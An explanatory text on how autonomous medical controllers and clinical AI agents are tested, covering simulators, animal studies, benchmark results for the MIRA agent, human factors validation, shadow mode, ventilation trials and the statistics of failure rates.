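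Realistic simulators add delays, sensor errors and disturbances such as meals or bleeding. Developers can run the same virtual patients with two versions of a controller, so that any difference in the results comes from the controller. They can also disconnect a sensor or triple a dose without hurting anyone.

### The diabetes simulator that replaced animal tests

Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built the best-known medical simulator, which models type 1 diabetes. In 2008 the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal tests of insulin controllers before the first human trials, but not for the trials themselves.

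The simulator's developers had good reason to replace animals, because dogs and pigs handle glucose and insulin differently from people, and a study of a few animals cannot reproduce the differences between a small child and a large adult. The simulator had 300 virtual patients, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. Its equations drew on studies in which researchers used chemical tracers to follow the glucose from a meal in 204 people without diabetes. The developers then changed the model to represent people whose bodies no longer make insulin.

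The original simulator did not model glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it falls too low, or changes in a person's sensitivity to insulin during the day. Later versions added both. Exercise, illness and stress are harder to represent, and missed meal announcements occur in a simulation only if the researcher writes them into the scenario.

A failure in simulation is more informative than a success. A developer whose controller causes severe low glucose in virtual patients has good reason to fix it before going further. If the controller causes none, she knows it can handle the problems the modellers included, but a real patient with influenza may still present one they left out.

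### When controller and simulator share data

A simulation can also make a controller look better than it is if both contain the same mistake. Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues (2011) faced this problem in *Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system* when they tested LIR, a controller that decides when to give fluid to patients who are losing blood.

LIR relies mainly on pulse-pressure variation, a measure of how much the strength of the pulse changes with each breath from a ventilator. A large variation suggests that more fluid would help the heart pump more blood. To calculate how much it would help, the researchers used measurements from 414 patients before and after each received half a litre of fluid. No commercial simulator included pulse-pressure variation, so the team built their own simulator and used data from the same 414 patients to model the variation.

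Suppose those data overstated how well fluid works when the variation is 15%. LIR would give fluid at 15%, and the simulated patient would improve because the simulator contained the same error. A real patient might get no benefit, and the extra fluid could collect in her lungs.

After a simulated loss of two litres of blood in 20 minutes, simulated patients treated by LIR finished with their hearts pumping an average of 6.4 litres a minute, compared with 3.2 for those who received only a slow, fixed infusion. The researchers also compared LIR with 20 anaesthetists, 11 of them still in training. LIR began giving fluid about five and a half minutes earlier, and its patients' hearts pumped an average of 5.9 litres a minute, compared with 5.2 under the anaesthetists. Blood pressure did not differ significantly. The anaesthetists saw only a computer screen and a few scripted messages, whereas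 in an operating theatre they could have watched the bleeding.

Rinehart and colleagues tested for circularity by adding errors to the pulse-pressure readings. Some readings were consistently too high or too low by up to 5 percentage points, some fluctuated by that amount, and some did both. With both errors, a true value of 15% could appear as anything from 5% to 25%. LIR still kept the heart's average output between 6.2 and 6.3 litres a minute in every condition, and the average volume of fluid changed by less than 50 millilitres out of about 2,500.

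This test shows that LIR can tolerate inaccurate readings, but it only partly addresses the circularity because the researchers changed the controller's measurements and not how the simulated body responded to fluid. A stronger test would use a simulator based on other patients, or include virtual patients whose response to fluid contradicts the original data. Rinehart and colleagues acknowledge that only studies independent of their simulator can settle the question. The FDA now recommends comparing a patient model's predictions with data that its developers did not use to build it.

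The study also shows how a controller can reach its target while the patient gets worse. LIR sets the amount of fluid but not the type, and the simulation included no blood for transfusion. The researchers warn that in a slow, steady bleed, LIR would keep replacing lost blood with clear fluid until the patient died of anaemia. A supervising doctor has to recognise when the patient needs blood. Two of the researchers own a patent on the system, which is another reason to want independent tests.

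### Fully automated life support in pigs

Animal tests can reveal interactions that developers have not modelled. In *Fully automated life support*, Klingert, Peter and colleagues (2018) connected each of three healthy, anaesthetised pigs to five controllers for 72 hours. The controllers managed fluid, glucose, calcium, blood acidity and exhaled carbon dioxide.

Four of the controllers used fuzzy logic, which lets a measurement belong partly to two categories. A calcium level might count as mostly "normal" and slightly "low", so the controller would raise the infusion a little instead of waiting for the level to cross a fixed threshold. The fluid controller used a simpler rule. It briefly raised the pressure in the pig's lungs and gave more fluid if blood pressure changed by more than a set amount.

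| Variable | Measurements within the normal range |
|---|---|
| Glucose | 98% |
| Exhaled carbon dioxide | 98% |
| Base excess (a measure of the blood's acid balance) | 89% |
| Calcium | 73% |

Calcium did worst partly because the controllers interfered with one another. When the fluid controller sped up its infusion, the extra liquid diluted the calcium in the blood. The calcium controller could not respond until the next blood test, which the team ran only every two hours. When the fluid controller slowed its infusion, glucose rose because there was less liquid to dilute the sugar infusion. Each controller might have passed a test on its own. Klingert and colleagues conclude that such controllers need to exchange information, so that the calcium controller can prepare for dilution.

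The title overstates what the system did, because people turned the pigs and cleared their airways, and the anaesthetic and the oxygen setting stayed fixed. The study also had no comparison group. A healthy pig's pancreas regulates its glucose, so the 98% figure does not show how much the controller contributed. Klingert and colleagues compare it favourably with about 71% for artificial-pancreas systems, but those systems treat people who cannot make insulin.

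The researchers observed the three pigs for a total of 216 hours, but long observation cannot make up for a small number of animals. They took blood about 36 times from each pig, and an unusual response in one pig would have affected all of that pig's results. They found no visible damage when they examined the pigs after death. This supports the claim that the system can run for three days, but critically ill patients would be a much harder test.

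### Measuring how well a controller keeps to its target

The share of measurements in range does not show how far the others were from it. Researchers therefore also calculate the percentage error of each reading:

error = 100 × (measured value − target) / target

They usually report bias and inaccuracy. Bias is the median error, which shows whether the controller tends to run high or low. Inaccuracy is the median size of the error, ignoring its sign, which shows the typical distance from the target. Both belong to the Varvel criteria, which Avital and colleagues include among the standard engineering measures of closed-loop systems.

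For a target of 65 mmHg, five readings give these errors:

| Reading (mmHg) | Error | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | −7.7% | 7.7% |
| 63 | −3.1% | 3.1% |
| 65 | 0% | 0% |
| 66 | +1.5% | 1.5% |
| 70 | +7.7% | 7.7% |

The median error is 0%, so the controller has no bias. The absolute errors are 0%, 1.5%, 3.1%, 7.7% and 7.7%, so the controller's inaccuracy, which is their median, is 3.1%.

If the lowest reading were 35 instead of 60, its error would be −46.2%, and a pressure that low can quickly damage the brain and kidneys. But the bias would still be 0% and the inaccuracy 3.1%, because both are medians, and a median depends only on the middle of the sorted list.

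The problem remains even with more data. If a pump records pressure every minute for two hours, ten minutes at 35 mmHg make up only 8% of the readings and may barely move either median. A developer should also report the lowest pressure, the longest period below a danger limit and the results for the worst-affected patients. For the patient with internal bleeding, even these measures would look good until the pump reached its maximum dose. The rising dose would be the warning, so the test needs to record both dose and pressure.

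### MIRA and the simulated hospital record

A language-model agent that orders tests and prescribes drugs needs a different kind of simulation, in which researchers give it a copy of a hospital record system and cases whose outcomes they already know. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test for such agents, runs each task on its own server with one patient's record, where the agent can read notes and write orders without affecting anyone. Each server follows FHIR, the standard major hospital systems use to exchange data.

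The most ambitious test so far is of MIRA, an agent that handles an emergency visit from the first question to admission. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested it on 574 cases from a hospital in Boston, covering eight diagnoses such as appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer. Each case runs as follows:

1. A second language model plays the patient and answers questions from the documented history.
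2. MIRA requests examinations, blood tests and scans from coded lists, which prevent it from ordering tests that do not exist.
3. The simulated record returns the results that the hospital recorded at the time.
4. MIRA makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs, schedules any operation and admits the patient.

The researchers also tested the simulated patient. It gave consistent answers to differently worded questions 99.4% of the time and never revealed the diagnosis too early in 933 conversations. This reliability makes the test fair to everyone who takes it, but real patients in an emergency department can be confused, forget things and contradict themselves.

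MIRA correctly diagnosed 88.9% of the 574 cases. Its accuracy was highest for appendicitis, at 98.6%, and lowest for pneumonia, at 72.4%. For comparison, doctors worked through 311 of the cases in the same simulated record.

| Who diagnosed the 311 cases | Correct |
|---|---|
| MIRA | 87.8% |
| Four board-certified physicians | 78.1% |
| Six physicians, four of them still in training | 71.1% |

MIRA also requested about 51% of the blood measurements that the Boston hospital had made, compared with 28% for the board-certified physicians. This may explain part of its lead. The record offered no ready-made panels, so ordering routine blood tests meant selecting each measurement separately, which is easy for a program but tedious for a doctor. A referee in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) called the exercise "optimized for an AI agent not a human".

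#### Safety errors

A board-certified physician checked MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients and found no serious drug interactions, no drugs that conflicted with a recorded allergy and no unsafe opioid prescriptions. Three patients had duplicated treatments, which the physician considered reasonable but poorly explained. With only 56 patients, the true rate of serious interactions could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence.

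The details of the prescriptions contained more errors. Of 468 prescriptions, 15 had the wrong route (such as by mouth or into a vein), 11 had the wrong number for the dose and 8 had the wrong unit. The route was correct in 97% of prescriptions, but each patient had about eight prescriptions. If each route error affected a different patient, about one patient in four had a drug ordered by the wrong route.

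In a separate test of 80 constructed cases of pneumonia and blood clots in the lung, a modified version of MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a hospital bed and 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. Admitting a patient unnecessarily is safer for that patient than wrongly sending them home, but it may leave a full hospital without a bed for someone else.

Ferber and colleagues also changed the simulated patients in six ways, for example by making them anxious or having them speak only French, and describe MIRA's accuracy as stable. But accuracy fell by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 17.5) when they changed the patient's sex. The drop was not statistically significant after they corrected for six comparisons. With only 80 cases per comparison, that result does not rule out a difference large enough to matter.

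#### What old cases cannot show

The simulated record does not change in response to treatment. If MIRA prescribes the wrong antibiotic, the patient's fever does not rise the next day, so MIRA never has to detect and correct the mistake. Even in the simple blood-pressure model above, the patient responds to each dose. The test therefore measures whether MIRA's initial plan resembles good care, but not whether MIRA would keep the patient safe as her condition changed.

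Old records also contain results only for the tests that doctors ordered at the time. In the version the referees reviewed, the system returned "N/A" when an agent asked for any other test, so a useful scan that nobody had ordered could never help MIRA. The mere presence of a scan result also suggested that the original doctors had thought the scan worthwhile.

The choice of cases also made the task easier. Ferber and colleagues included patients only if the emergency department's initial diagnosis matched the one at discharge. This was meant to ensure that the first day's data would be enough to make the diagnosis, but it excluded cases that had misled the original doctors. Those patients could benefit most from a second opinion and be harmed most by a confident wrong answer.

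The researchers responded to some of the referees' objections. The referees had criticised the original comparison with six doctors, mostly trainees, so the published paper added the four board-certified physicians. This narrowed MIRA's lead from about 17 percentage points to about 10. The researchers recruited these physicians in Germany, where emergency medicine is not a separate specialty, so the results still do not show how MIRA compares with emergency specialists.

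Scoring also caused problems. In the earlier version, MIRA matched 94.6% of the drugs patients were already taking, compared with 5.1% for doctors. According to the *Peer Review File*, many doctors had written "Continue home meds", a normal instruction that the scoring counted as no match. The gap mostly reflected whether someone had listed every drug.

An agent can also reach the right diagnosis by a poor method, such as guessing pneumonia before looking at the chest X-ray. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) therefore assesses how an agent searches the record as well as its final answer. Searching is still difficult for some agents. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026), the best system correctly answered 77% of questions about patients' records, a score its developers considered well below the standard for autonomous clinical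 use.

MIRA's planning tool used o1-preview, a model from 2024. Newer models would probably score higher, but a higher score on the same cases would not remove the limits of the test. Although access to the database requires registration, MIRA's underlying models may have been trained on some of these records, so Ferber and colleagues suggest treating the results as a possible upper bound. They expect hospitals to begin with narrower tasks, such as listing a patient's current medicines or drafting requests to other departments, with a physician reviewing the work.

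## Testing the clinician and machine together

A machine can pass every test on simulated patients and still harm real ones, because people set it up, supply some of its information and take over when it fails. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two blood-pressure pumps. Pump A develops a dangerous fault in 1 case in 1,000, and staff recover from half of those faults in time. Pump B develops dangerous faults twice as often, but its alarms are clearer and staff recover from 90% of them in time. Pump A would do better in bench tests of the machines alone, but in 10,000 cases its faults would harm 5 patients, compared with 2 for Pump B.

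Staff may also check patients less often once a machine is monitoring them, or ignore good advice, as many clinical officers did in the Kenyan trial. Only a test that includes people can reveal these problems.

| Test | Patients | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human factors validation | None | Whether users can perform the critical tasks | Habits that form over months |
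| Simulated ward with planted faults | None | Whether staff notice a fault and recover from it | Behaviour when faults are rare |
| Shadow mode | Real, but the machine does not affect their care | Quality of the output on current patients | How staff respond to the output |
| Supervised first use | A few | Problems in everyday work | Rare harm |
| Randomised trial | Hundreds or thousands | Effect on patients compared with other care | Very rare harm |

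### Human factors validation

Human factors validation tests whether the intended users can operate a finished device safely in realistic conditions. In the United States, manufacturers can follow the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The test centres on critical tasks, which the FDA's draft guidance *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022) defines as tasks that could cause serious harm if the user performs them wrongly or not at all. For a blood-pressure pump, these would include entering the drug's concentration, levelling the pressure sensor with the heart and taking over when the signal fails.

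The manufacturer decides in advance what counts as success on each task. Participants then work through the tasks in a natural order while observers record errors and "close calls", in which someone makes a dangerous mistake but corrects it in time. Testers ask directly about knowledge that some tasks require but observers cannot see, such as when not to use the device. They also interview each participant afterwards to find out how and why any errors happened. The interviews cannot replace observation, because people may not notice their own errors.

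The FDA gives a hypothetical example in which three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. In the interviews, they say the on-screen options confused them. Two others who made no error report the same confusion. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again, and nobody repeats the mistake.

Participants need to resemble the real users. People with diabetes may have damaged eyesight or numb fingers, so a test of an insulin pump should include some people with these impairments. The manufacturer's employees should not normally take part. Training should match what users will get in practice, and testers should then wait an hour or even several days before the test, because people forget. If participants fail a critical task and the manufacturer responds with more training or a clearer manual, it has to show that the change works.

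#### What 15 participants can detect

In its 2016 guidance, the FDA generally recommends testing at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. A test of a pump for both anaesthetists and intensive-care nurses would therefore need at least 30 participants.

If a proportion *q* of users would make a particular error, the chance that none of *n* participants makes it is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

For an error that 1 user in 10 would make, this is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%.

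| Users who would make the error | Chance that 15 participants all avoid it | Chance that 30 all avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.2% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 | 21% | 4% |
| 1 in 20 | 46% | 21% |
| 1 in 100 | 86% | 74% |

A test with 15 participants will usually reveal a design that confuses many people, but it can easily miss a mistake that few people make. A manufacturer would need 299 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that 1 user in 100 makes.

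The FDA supports its figure with a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people used a piece of software. Samples of 15 users revealed an average of 97% of the known problems and never less than 90%. But the known problems were only those revealed by the 60 users, so the study could not count any that all 60 had missed. The FDA acknowledges that the chance of finding a problem varies with the user and the problem. It also describes validation as mainly qualitative, meant to find the cause of an error rather than its frequency. Interviews help find causes because someone who avoids an error may still point out what nearly caused it.

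The FDA revised its human factors guidance for medical devices on 3 August 2026. According to the consultancy Emergo by UL (*FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices*, 2026), the revision mainly updates definitions, and manufacturers must still test representative users from each distinct group.

#### Extra tests for closed-loop devices

In its guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA says that if the instructions tell a user to recognise an unsafe condition and step in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this adequately controls the risk. Such tests directly check whether a supervisor can do what the design requires.

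A sample of 15 anaesthetists provides weak evidence of how often takeovers fail. Even if all 15 succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. That rate may be acceptable for a rare fault with a second safeguard, but not for a fault that happens every week.

The FDA also recommends scenarios and questionnaires designed to reveal automation bias and complacency. Both are hard to produce in a short test session, because people are usually alert when they first use a device. The agency accepts that simulations may not predict such errors and that some devices may need testing during real use.

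Training should cover when the device changes mode by itself, how to switch automation off and how to tell that the controller is near its limits. One sign is a pump delivering its maximum dose to a patient who does not respond. The FDA suggests letting trainees experience automation failures, missed warnings and their own complacency during practice. A manufacturer that gives this training to test participants must also give it to its customers, because otherwise the test measures people who are better prepared than the real users.

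### Simulated wards with planted faults

Researchers can test takeovers more thoroughly by building a simulated ward and making the machine fail. A test of the blood-pressure pump might run as follows:

1. The researchers choose faults from the hazard analysis, including some that trigger no alarm, such as a sensor left at the wrong height when someone raises the bed.
2. They define detection, takeover and correct recovery in advance, and set the time after which the patient would come to harm.
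3. Participants use the working pump long enough to get used to it, while other patients and phone calls compete for their attention.
4. The fault starts at a time they cannot predict. In some sessions, no fault occurs.
5. A comparison group manages the same patient by hand.

The pump can be real, as in a hardware-in-the-loop test, and an experimenter can play a colleague, as in the eye-tracking study of unsafe dosing advice.

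Suppose 20 anaesthetists face a fault that will harm the patient after five minutes, with these results:

| Outcome | Anaesthetists |
|---|---|
| Noticed that something was wrong | 16 |
| Noticed and took control within five minutes | 13 |
| Took control in time and gave the right treatment | 11 |

The team protected the patient in 55% of sessions (95% confidence interval 32% to 77%). Reporting only the average takeover time would be misleading, because it would leave out the four anaesthetists who never noticed the fault and so never took over. The sessions without faults also matter because they show how often people stop a pump that is working properly.

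The main weakness of such a test is that the machine fails more often than it would in practice. If a fault occurs in 1 operation in 200, researchers would have to simulate about 4,000 operations to see it 20 times, so they plant faults more often. Participants who know they are in a simulation also expect trouble. Clinicians will probably be worse at detecting faults on a real ward, where a nurse may have gone months without seeing the pump fail.

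In *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, Shaikh and Eppich (2026) argue that medical simulation should treat AI as a team member and deliberately expose clinicians to its errors. The simulated AI should match a real clinical system in how long it takes to respond, how it expresses uncertainty and how it fails, rather than behave like an ideal colleague. Clinicians would also practise asking it for information, because people tend to exchange only brief, task-focused messages with an AI and may miss useful information it has.

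Such teamwork is difficult to measure because the standard scoring tools for operating theatres and emergency teams assess how people work with one another. Shaikh and Eppich note that these tools do not cover whether trust is well calibrated or whether a decision to override the machine was good. They propose new tools, along with briefings before each scenario that explain the AI's role and known limits. Such a briefing is good training, but it spoils the test if it mentions a fault that researchers have planted.

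The paper is a proposal and presents no new experiment. Shaikh and Eppich call for studies that follow trainees into practice, because no one knows whether clinicians who handle a simulated AI well will also handle a real one well.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a system processes live data and stores its outputs, but nobody acts on them. This reveals problems that testing on old records can miss, such as blood results that arrive two hours late or a new monitor that sends data in a different format. It also shows how much work the system would create. If it raised one alarm per patient every six hours, a 24-bed unit would get 96 alarms a day, or one every 15 minutes.

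Shadow mode cannot test clinicians' reliance on a program, because they do not see its output. If the hospital shows it to them, their decisions may change and the system is no longer in shadow mode. A program that performs very well in shadow mode can therefore still mislead clinicians once they start using it.

Shadow mode has a further problem with closed-loop controllers, because each reading depends on the doses already given. Suppose the pump proposes a large dose increase at 10:00 but the nurse makes a small one. The reading at 10:05 reflects her dose, so researchers can judge the pump's 10:00 proposal but not how the pump would have managed the next hour. Shadow mode can also cause integral windup, because the pump keeps adding up errors that it cannot correct.

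The clinician's decision is also an imperfect standard. Researchers can often use a biopsy or another test to settle a disagreement between the program and the doctor about a diagnosis. Disagreements about a dose are harder to settle because the patient received only one of the two doses, and researchers cannot observe how she would have responded to the other.

### First use on patients

The next step is to use the system on a small number of patients under close supervision. DECIDE-AI, a guideline published in 2022 by an international group of researchers, sets out what to report from such early studies. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe the users and their training, how often users departed from the system's recommendations and why, any errors and their effect on patients, and any change in how staff work. They should also report how users'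 performance changes as they gain experience.

DECIDE-AI was written for decision-support systems, so researchers studying an autonomous medical system would also need to report how often clinicians took over, how long each takeover took and whether the machine or the clinician started it. The guideline sets no minimum level of performance, so a study can follow it fully even if the system it describes is dangerous.

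Close supervision makes early use safer but less realistic. The FDA warns that participants in clinical studies usually get different training and more supervision than ordinary users. If an engineer stands beside the pump for the first 20 patients, the takeover times will be poor evidence of how quickly clinicians would take over on a night shift with no engineer present.

A randomised trial can then show whether patients do better. Researchers must decide whether to randomise patients or clinicians. Using the system for some patients may change how a doctor treats her others, which would make the two groups harder to compare. The Kenyan trial reduced this problem by randomising clinical officers rather than patients.

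### Automated ventilation, from early studies to a large trial

INTELLiVENT-ASV, a ventilator mode from Hamilton Medical, has been through several of these stages. It adjusts the size and rate of breaths to keep exhaled carbon dioxide in range while limiting the work of breathing. It also adjusts the oxygen supply and the pressure that holds the lungs open between breaths, and gradually reduces its support as the patient recovers.

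IntelliVent-ASV's predecessor, ASV, set only the size and rate of breaths. von Platen and colleagues describe a study of 243 patients in which ASV chose different combinations of size and rate for lungs in different conditions. *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients* reports a later observational study of the fully automated mode. Intensive care staff could use it for 95% of the total ventilation time, and the researchers concluded that it seemed safe. One of them was Hamilton's head of research, and another later joined the company part-time.

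*Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, a later small randomised study, covered 24 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Over 48 hours, staff made a median of 2 manual adjustments with the automated mode and 17 without it. Patients' oxygen was in the best range 78% of the time with the automated mode, compared with 44% without it. However, the automated mode gave slightly larger breaths, which can strain injured lungs.

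None of this showed that patients recovered sooner. In *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality*, the protocol for a larger trial called ACTiVE, the researchers wrote that evidence of benefit was largely lacking, though they expected automation to shorten patients' time on the ventilator.

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports on 1,201 patients at seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland.

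| Outcome | Automated | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive and off the ventilator, of the first 28 (median) | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Died within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Severe lack of oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Needed rescue treatment, such as turning onto the front | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The first two differences were not statistically significant, and the last two were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Ventilation quality was better with automation, but The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal by an intensive-care review site, notes that only 13% of patients had enough data to measure it.

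The result depends partly on the care the machine was compared with. The conventional group received careful, protocol-based care, and staff checked at least three times a day whether each patient could come off the ventilator. In both groups, a clinician decided when to remove the breathing tube. More than half of the patients were on a ventilator because of a cardiac arrest or a neurological problem, so many may have needed it until they woke up, however well it was adjusted. Automation might help more in a hospital with fewer specialists, but the trial did not test that.

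The Bottom Line goes too far in concluding that the trial establishes the safety of automated ventilation. The confidence interval for the risk of death ran from 14% lower to 25% higher with automation, and the trial excluded patients with severe obesity and several lung and nerve diseases. About a fifth of the randomised patients were also missing from the analysis because the researchers did not obtain written consent, although the numbers were similar in both groups.

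The automated mode ran for a median of 96% of the hours it was supposed to, which is good evidence that staff can work with it. If it also saves as much manual work as the 24-patient study suggested, a hospital might reasonably adopt it even if it doesn't improve survival. The hospital would still need to know how quickly staff notice when the ventilator is wrong, which was not among the trial's main outcomes.

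### What a clean record can prove

Developers often point out that a system has treated many patients without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 250 cases without a failure, the number of patients in the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot, the failure rate could be as high as 1.2%. In a service that handles 100,000 cases a year, that would be 1,200 failures.

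A developer needs about 3,000 cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that failures occur in fewer than 1 case in 1,000. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700 cases. No trial before approval will be large enough for an event that kills 1 patient in 100,000, so hospitals and manufacturers have to keep counting these deaths after the device is on sale.

The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. If reviewers catch only half of failures, 250 cases with none reported are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.4%. The calculation also assumes that the failure rate is the same for all patients. If only 10 of the 250 had kidney disease, the rate among such patients could be as high as 26%. The results also apply only to the software version in use at the time and to the way people used it then.

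### Testing for goal alignment

A system can have a low failure rate and still pursue the wrong goal, so developers would ideally test goal alignment before use as well. They could compare the system's choices with patients' stated preferences. For an insulin pump, researchers could show each patient pairs of possible nights, such as one with a brief low of 60 mg/dL and one with several hours at 240, and ask which she would prefer. They would then give the controller forecasts that force the same choices and count how often its choices match hers.

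An average agreement rate can hide large differences between patients. Suppose the controller agrees with 40 patients 80% of the time on average. It could agree with every patient 80% of the time, or with 32 of them 90% of the time and the other 8 only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance when there are two options. Patients also contradict themselves. If they give the same answer on two occasions only 85% of the time, a controller that agrees with them 80% of the time is doing about as well as anyone could expect. Asking patients the same questions twice, a few weeks apart, would show how consistent they are.

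Stated preferences don't capture everything patients want, since someone who has never had a severe low may choose differently after her first one. Researchers should therefore include people who have experienced both outcomes and repeat the questions after patients have used the pump.

Another kind of test makes two targets conflict. Clinicians and patients first agree on which target should give way, and engineers then simulate a patient in whom the machine cannot meet both.

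| Conflict | Behaviour they might agree on | Result that fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| A ventilator can correct carbon dioxide only with breaths large enough to injure the lung | Let carbon dioxide rise and alert staff | Breaths exceed the limit |
| A resuscitation system can raise blood pressure only by giving more fluid than the lungs can tolerate | Stop at the fluid limit and call a clinician | Fluid continues because pressure is still low |
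| An insulin pump can prevent a high after dinner only by risking a low overnight | Accept the high, if the wearer prefers it | The pump gives the extra insulin |

The right way to resolve a conflict can depend on the patient. After a brain injury, high carbon dioxide can raise the pressure inside the skull, so clinicians might want the ventilator to alert them much sooner. A machine that resolves a conflict the same way every time would pass the test for only some patients.

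Current rules require only part of this. The worst-case tests that the FDA expects can include conflicts between targets, but neither its closed-loop guidance nor its human factors guidance sets a minimum for agreement with individual patients' preferences. Since 2016 the agency has invited manufacturers to submit studies of how patients weigh benefits against risks, but these studies are voluntary and usually concern whether a device is worth having at all. The EU AI Act's articles on human oversight do not set a minimum either, because they concern the supervisor's control of the system. A manufacturer can therefore get approval for a controller that holds its target well without showing that patients would have chosen that target.

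### When the machine changes after approval

Each software update could change how well the clinician and machine work together. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan includes the intended changes, the method for testing each one and a risk assessment. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. UpDoc has permission to alter the default settings of its insulin app under such a plan. In 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, agreed on guiding principles under which a plan should cover specific, limited changes and be based on evidence.

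These plans mostly test the machine, but improving the machine does not always improve the team's results. Suppose a program is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and doctors catch 6 of those errors, so 4 affect patients. A new version is wrong in only 5 cases, but if doctors trust it more and catch just 1 of those errors, 4 still affect patients.

In May 2026, the FDA published final guidance on the human factors evidence manufacturers should include in their applications (FDA, 2026). *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of an FDA briefing in July, explains the guidance's three categories.

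| Category | Typical change | What the manufacturer submits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing that affects how people use the device | A conclusion and a short summary |
| 2 | A change in use that affects no critical task, or a simple and familiar design | Reasons why no new validation test is needed |
| 3 | A change to critical tasks on a complex device, such as a new touchscreen for programming a pump | A full report with a new validation test |

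In one of the FDA's examples for Category 1, a manufacturer improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut and leaves the screen unchanged, so it does not have to submit a new test with doctors. But if the new version marks twice as many lesions, or misses a different kind, doctors may search the rest of the image differently.

The boundary is less clear for an autonomous medical system. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, reports that the FDA's revised guidance lists "device logic" as an example of a user interface. An update that made a blood-pressure pump leave automatic mode sooner would change the pump's logic and affect a critical task, so a manufacturer should probably treat it as Category 3. An update that only made the pump's doses more accurate might count as Category 1, although it could also make staff less watchful.

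The categories determine only what a manufacturer submits. At the briefing, the FDA said that manufacturers must still follow their own procedures to decide when a new validation test is necessary. Thus, no general rule requires retesting the team whenever the model changes.

A sensible procedure would include a retest when an update changes which errors the machine makes, how often it raises an alarm or when it hands over control. The manufacturer could repeat the planted-fault scenarios with people who have used the old version for months, since their habits could lead to mistakes after the update. New users would be easier to recruit, but they don't have these habits.
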